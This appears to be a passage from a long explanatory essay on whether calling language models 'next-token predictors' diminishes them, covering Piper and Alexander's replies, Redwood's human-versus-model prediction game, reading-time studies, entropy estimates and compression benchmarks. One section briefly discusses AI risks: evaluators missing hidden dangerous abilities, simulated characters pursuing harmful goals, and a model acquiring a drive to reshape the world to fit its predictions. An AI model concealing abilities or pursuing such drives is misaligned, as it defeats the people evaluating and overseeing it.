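By 2026 the phrase "next-token predictor" had become a common way to dismiss language models. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that they produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. Kelsey Piper answered in The Argument with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, calling his claim "highbrow misinformation", a term for statements that are rarely technically false but always misleading.

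Piper argued that prediction is only the first stage of training. To show what prediction alone produces, she installed the purely pretrained version of GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with an invented president who resigned amid criticism and later entered Congress. After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people approve of. She credited this later training with almost all of the intelligent behavior that users see.

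GPT-2 had only been pretrained and is also very small by current standards, so the demonstration mixes two differences. GPT-3 had also only been pretrained, and it answered about 30 percent of factual questions when the prompt contained examples. One reader replied to Piper that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that later training only shifts their predictions, and that nearly all their information comes from pretraining.

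Both have a point, because they use "prediction" in different senses. The reader was describing the form of the output, since a finished chatbot still assigns a probability to every possible next token. Piper was describing the output's purpose, which changes during training. After pretraining, the probabilities are forecasts of what comes next in a text that someone wrote. After reinforcement learning, they no longer forecast any existing text and reflect which tokens tended to lead to rewarded answers.

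Scott Alexander, who had defended GPT-2 in 2019, took a different approach in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He accepted the description of AI as a next-token predictor but denied that it diminishes AI. He argued that the description applies at only one of several levels. Evolution shaped the human brain as AI companies shape their models, and both relied on a learning method that predicts what comes next, a sensation for the brain and a token for the model. In both cases, learning produces a model of the world, and the thinking happens in that model. For example, people don't think about sex when they do arithmetic, although evolution selected their brains for reproduction.

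As evidence from inside a model, Alexander cited a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's language model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, Claude must keep track of how many characters are already on the line. Alexander explained, in what he called a half-hearted attempt, that it represents the count as a position on a curve winding through six dimensions and compares it with the expected line length by rotating such curves. This process does not resemble looking up how often a line break follows a particular word. He found something similarly strange in research on the brain cells that track a person's location.

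Alexander's comparison supports Kulveit against Yudkowsky, because if brains also learn by prediction, training a model on prediction is no reason to expect it to think in alien ways. The line-break study is mixed evidence, though, since a person at a typewriter would watch the margin or listen for the bell. Alexander's account of the brain relies on predictive coding, a theory that neuroscientists take increasingly seriously but haven't established as a complete explanation. His argument removes a reason for denying that models think, but it isn't evidence that any particular model thinks well.

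The two replies to the dismissal are in tension. Piper defended the models by attributing their abilities mostly to something other than predicting text, while Alexander emphasized how much prediction can produce. Someone who accepts Piper's account therefore has less reason to believe the learnability claim.

### Which warnings need the ceiling claim

The ceiling claim refutes the safety argument that human-written data will keep a model at human level. The list of primes is enough to show that the training objective contains no such limit. This holds even if no model ever gets close to the ceiling.

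A forecast that pretraining will produce superhuman systems requires the learnability claim to hold well above human level, with the text and computing power that companies can obtain. Kulveit's and Christiano's objections apply here, as does Sutskever's concern that there is only one internet.

Yudkowsky's warning that models may think in unfamiliar ways depends on their task being different from living a human life. The same reviewer observed that it hardly matters whether the task is also harder. A calculator, for example, works differently from a person, even though people can multiply too. If a model's reasoning is alien, people can't safely judge the model by how human its sentences look, even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

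The actress comparison similarly implies that a poor answer doesn't reveal the most a model can do, because a model that can play both an expert and a beginner will perform badly when the text calls for a beginner. Janus made this point about GPT-3, whose test scores repeatedly rose when someone found a better prompt. An evaluator can therefore miss a dangerous ability, even one within the human range.

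Several other risks don't require a superhuman predictor either. The characters janus described can have any goals, and a villain with ordinary human skill can do harm, especially if the model's owner runs thousands of copies. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* noted that language models currently lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and observing the effects. If people close that loop, he argued, a model might acquire a drive to reduce its prediction errors by changing the world to fit its predictions. In that case, janus's reassurance would no longer hold.

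Reinforcement learning makes the ceiling claim matter less for forecasts. The reviewer who accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey also remarked that by 2024 it had little practical importance what a model trained only on human text could do, because companies were adding synthetic data and other kinds of training. A model rewarded for correct proofs or working programs can surpass the people whose text it first learned from, even if predicting that text would never have made it that capable. AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning to predict human moves.

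## People against models at predicting text, 2022 to 2026

Yudkowsky and his critics argued about how far a text predictor could surpass people in principle. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported in a 2022 forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, that small language models had already surpassed people at predicting ordinary web pages. Most earlier figures for human prediction came from a few passages of one biography or from indirect calculations.

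### The next-token game

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a website game in which players saw the beginning of a random web page and guessed the next token. After each guess, the site revealed the right token and the player guessed the one after it. The players were Redwood staff and advisors and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour.

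Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 got 56 percent right on the same text (the forum post had reported 49 percent). Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

The players scored lower than Shannon's first subject, who guessed 69 percent of letters correctly, but their task was harder. Most tokens are whole words, so the players almost always had to guess at the beginning of a word, where Shannon's subject made most errors.

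Tokens put people at a disadvantage, because a player may know which word comes next but not how the model's vocabulary divides it. When the researchers counted only tokens that were complete words, about 62 percent of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this came from removing the awkward tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

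Another possible explanation for the gap is that the models had seen the test pages in training. To check this, the researchers compared the GPT-Neo models' accuracy on text from their training set and on text held back from it. The smallest model got 48.1 percent on the training text and 48.3 percent on the held-back text, so memorization probably explains little of the gap. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite a neuroscience study that used a podcast transcript. The combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 percent of the time, and GPT-2's were right 36 percent of the time.

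### Asking people for probabilities

Training scores language models on the probability they give to the right token, which is not quite the same task as guessing the most likely token. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this objection to Shannon's game as well. Shannon's calculation assumes that people guess letters in order of probability, but someone who only tries to name the right letter has no reason to put their second and third guesses in that order.

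People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens at every step, so the Redwood researchers ran a second experiment. A player saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by the smallest GPT-2. The player chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that a given candidate was the real one.

These comparisons are enough to calculate a probability. If a player considers "eleven" twice as likely as "twelve" and four times as likely as "ten", and rules out everything else, the probability of "eleven" is 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 57 percent. Comparing the right token with every other one would take about 50,000 questions, so the researchers asked only about tokens that GPT-2 suggested and corrected for how likely it was to suggest each one.

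The 54 players did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the first because it covers only 120 tokens and assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind. It also depends heavily on how well people judge small probabilities. There are so many wrong tokens that even a player who gave each one the lowest permitted value, a 1 percent chance against the right token, would give the right token a probability of only about 0.2 percent. To allow for this, the researchers also scored the models with their answers rounded to the eleven values the players could choose from.

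The forum post had concluded that people predict worse than a model with only two layers. The paper's more modest main claim is that people are consistently worse than models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B or the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The researchers thought that with enough practice some people might beat medium-sized models, but that even the best would very probably lose to much larger ones.

### What the gap measures

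Commenters on the post disagreed about what the experiment had shown. One pointed out that programs are called "superhuman" at Go because they beat champions who have trained for years, whereas these players had practiced for a few hours at most. This limits the result, since nobody has measured how well a person with years of practice could predict the next token.

Another commenter argued that the task was different and harder for the players than for the models, because the players had to read a screen and turn a feeling about the text into a deliberate choice. The commenter said the brain may unconsciously predict words much more accurately, and thought people's skill at reading, writing and mathematics was better evidence of how well they predict. But this assumes that language skill comes from accurate prediction, which is part of what anyone claiming that language modeling is AI-complete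 has to show.

A third objection was that people and models should be compared on whole texts. An article by a person is something people plausibly write, while the models of 2022 tended to drift into incoherence. Someone replied that if the standard is whatever people write, then by definition no machine could surpass people.

Both sides were partly right, because the same error can matter little when a model predicts text and a lot when it writes text. Suppose that at every step a model puts 1 percent of its probability on nonsense and is otherwise perfect. When it predicts text that a person wrote, this raises its loss by only about 0.015 bits per token. When it writes a long text, it is almost certain to produce some nonsense, because the chance of having made an error grows with each token, as in the objection credited to LeCun. A model can therefore predict human text better than any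 person and still be easy to recognize as a machine.

Shlegeris and colleagues distinguished writing text from predicting it. Writing coherently about a late train takes only one good sentence, but predicting what somebody else wrote means weighing "late", "delayed", "held up" and every other wording. They described next-token prediction as substantially a matter of guessing sentence structure and word choice, which is not useful for most purposes. They thought it was still the best pretraining task because the data is so cheap.

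### Readers and their memory

More recent evidence comes from psychologists who measure how long people spend reading each word. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, so a model that expects the same words as people should predict where they slow down. Early studies found that the better a model predicted text, the better it matched people's reading times.

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this relationship has reversed in studies since about 2022. Beyond a certain point, models that predict text better match readers worse, because they find words predictable that surprise people. Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory:

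- A model remembers more of what it has read. Llama 3, a model from Meta, trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million by the age of 12. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model expects "Tupelo" and many readers don't.
- A model also keeps the current text in view. If a passage is repeated, the model gives the repeated words probabilities near 1. People do not predict them nearly as well.

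Several findings support this account. Proper names are much more predictable to models than to readers, and the difference is greater for larger models. Models trained on less text match readers better. Oh and Linzen call some of this evidence preliminary and correlational, and want new experiments because the data comparing people with models is still very incomplete. Reading times also reflect what people expect at normal reading speed, not how well they could predict if they stopped to think.

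If memory is the main cause, much of the models' lead over people comes from knowing more facts and phrases and remembering more of the page. This helps them predict text, but it doesn't require them to reason better than people.

### The entropy of English, measured with large models

Researchers can also use models in place of Shannon's subjects. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters predict long web pages. Given 100 characters of preceding text, the models scored within Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Their scores kept falling slowly as they saw more text, up to about 10,000 characters, and dropped below half a bit per character for some kinds of text.

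Shannon thought the entropy would level off at around 100 characters. Hilberg extrapolated the trend towards zero, and the new curves are consistent with his conclusion, although they fall much more slowly than he expected. The entropy of poems seems to level off, at a higher value than that of web pages or Wikipedia.

One reason for the decline is that a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain as the text goes on. For example, a company's name is easy to predict near the end of a long page about it. Scheibner and colleagues also counted how often characters occur at a given distance from each other, without using a language model, and found weak but real connections across thousands of characters. So the long-range structure is in the text itself. But some of the low scores may come from text resembling the models' training data, and the researchers say they can't separate this effect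 from that of long-range structure when they compare genres.

The researchers trained one of the four models themselves and scored it at intervals during training. Its predictions from short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. This fits Gwern Branwen's view that models learn local patterns first, though the result compares context lengths, not the difficulty of predictions.

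*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 2.56 nats per token, described in the paper as consistent with 1 bit per character. This is correct, since 2.56 nats are about 3.7 bits and the tokens average three to four characters. The difference between 1 bit and less than half a bit may come from the texts and how much of them the models were given. All of these figures are upper bounds.

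### A language model as a compressor

These scores translate directly into file sizes, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated. Marcus Hutter co-authored the Google DeepMind paper, which connected trained language models to an arithmetic coder. The coder starts with the stretch of the number line from 0 to 1 and narrows it according to the model's probabilities. In the paper's example, the text is "AIXI" and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. All of this is below 0.5, so the coder can already write its first binary digit, 0. The model then gives "I" a probability of 0.6, which leaves the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last two letters, seven binary digits identify the whole text.

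The table gives their results on enwik9, the file used for the Hutter Prize since 2020. The last column adds the size of the model, at two bytes per parameter.

| Compressor | Compressed text, as a share of the original | With the model included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common compression program | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on enwik8 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
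| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla's 8.3 percent is about 0.66 bits per character, well below the 0.886 of the latest prize record. Chinchilla compressed the file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, while a prize program can use everything it has read so far. But Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together are about 140 times the size of the file. It had also trained on Wikipedia, which the prize programs have to learn from the file itself. If both compression rates held on more text, Chinchilla would have to compress about 5 terabytes before its savings over the prize program offset its size.

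The prize counts the program's size, so a larger model is not always better. Delétang and colleagues showed with small transformers that each amount of text had a best model size, beyond which a larger model increased the combined size of the program and the compressed text.

The researchers also gave the models images and recorded speech, converted into bytes. Chinchilla compressed small grayscale pieces of photographs to 48.0 percent of their size and speech to 21.0 percent, while the specialized formats PNG and FLAC reached 58.5 and 30.3 percent at best. Chinchilla had trained almost entirely on text, so it must have picked up the patterns in each piece while compressing it. This is modest support for the learnability claim, since training on text produced a skill that extends beyond text. But when Chinchilla had to fill in the missing halves of photographs, the results were incoherent.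 The researchers also warn that good compression doesn't guarantee good output, because small errors accumulate.

### Compression scores and test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether better compression goes with greater ability, using 31 published models and 12 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of recent matching text (web pages, program code and mathematics papers) that the models were unlikely to have seen. They then compared each model's bits per character with its average test score.

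The points lay close to a falling straight line, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be an exact fit. Test scores differed from the line by about 3 percentage points. Within each area the correlation was about −0.95. The relationship held across models from different companies with different vocabularies and training text.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model's prediction score indicates something about its abilities, but the paper's phrase "universal principle" obscures the limits of that evidence. The researchers tested only 19 general-purpose models, from nine families, in all areas. They included only well-trained models and tests with short inputs. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the line for mathematics because these models scored higher than their compression predicted and had probably been trained on some of the test questions.

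The compressed text also has to match the skill being tested. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of program code. A single file, such as the one Mahoney proposed, would therefore not measure every ability. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relationship found for ordinary text carries over unchanged to code, which follows strict rules that natural language doesn't.

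A correlation among language models also doesn't show what a given prediction score means for other systems. Language models' predictions and test results rise together because more training text and computing power improve both. A Hutter Prize program can't answer any of the test questions even though it predicts encyclopedia text well, and the people in the Redwood game could answer many despite predicting badly.

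Even among language models, the relationship applies only to those with no training beyond pretraining. Huang and colleagues excluded models with further training because such models no longer predict arbitrary text. Since then, companies have relied more on reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's test scores without improving its predictions of web pages.

The KoLMogorov Test, proposed in 2025, measures compression in a way that makes word-by-word habits less useful. A model is given a sequence of text, sound, DNA or computer-generated data and has to write the shortest program that prints it. If the sequence is the first thousand square numbers, a model could earn a good prediction score by gradually becoming more confident about each next digit, but to write a short program it has to state the rule. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, did poorly. The test is closer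 to Hutter's theory than a prediction score is, but nobody can prove that a given program is the shortest, so the test can only rank answers against each other.

### What remains of Mahoney's benchmark

Mahoney wrote in 2000 that predicting text as well as a human amounts to solving the AI problem. The Redwood results are strong evidence against this. GPT-Neo-125M beat every human player at guessing tokens, but even GPT-2, which was many times larger, failed at translation and most factual questions.

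His forecast of the score was much better than his interpretation of it. GPT-2 scored within Shannon's range on Wikipedia text after training on about four times as much text as the upper end of his forecast, but it did not have general intelligence.

The Redwood players were not the best human predictors, and most were not well practiced, so a defender could reply that Mahoney meant the best predictors, working letter by letter with time to think. Shannon's subjects, who according to the forum post were his wife Mary and the engineer Barnard Oliver, may have been more skilled. But a benchmark that depends on exceptional guessers measures a special talent, and people don't generally think that someone who guesses tokens badly lacks general intelligence.

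The argument from P(s) doesn't justify the benchmark, because it holds only if the machine's distribution matches the human one, and a model can get the same score as a person while making entirely different errors.

These results don't affect the hardness claim, which concerns the best possible predictor, but they mean the human score can no longer mark progress toward that predictor. Because the entropy is unknown and the scores of Scheibner's models were still falling at 10,000 characters, nobody knows how much avoidable error remains in today's best models, or how much of it would take reasoning to remove.

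Models trained on human writing predict it better than the people who have tried, which gives the ceiling claim some support. But if Oh and Linzen are right about memory, the lead measured so far comes largely from recalling facts and repeated words. A better test would give people unlimited time and score only the tokens that depend on working something out, such as the result of an unpublished experiment.
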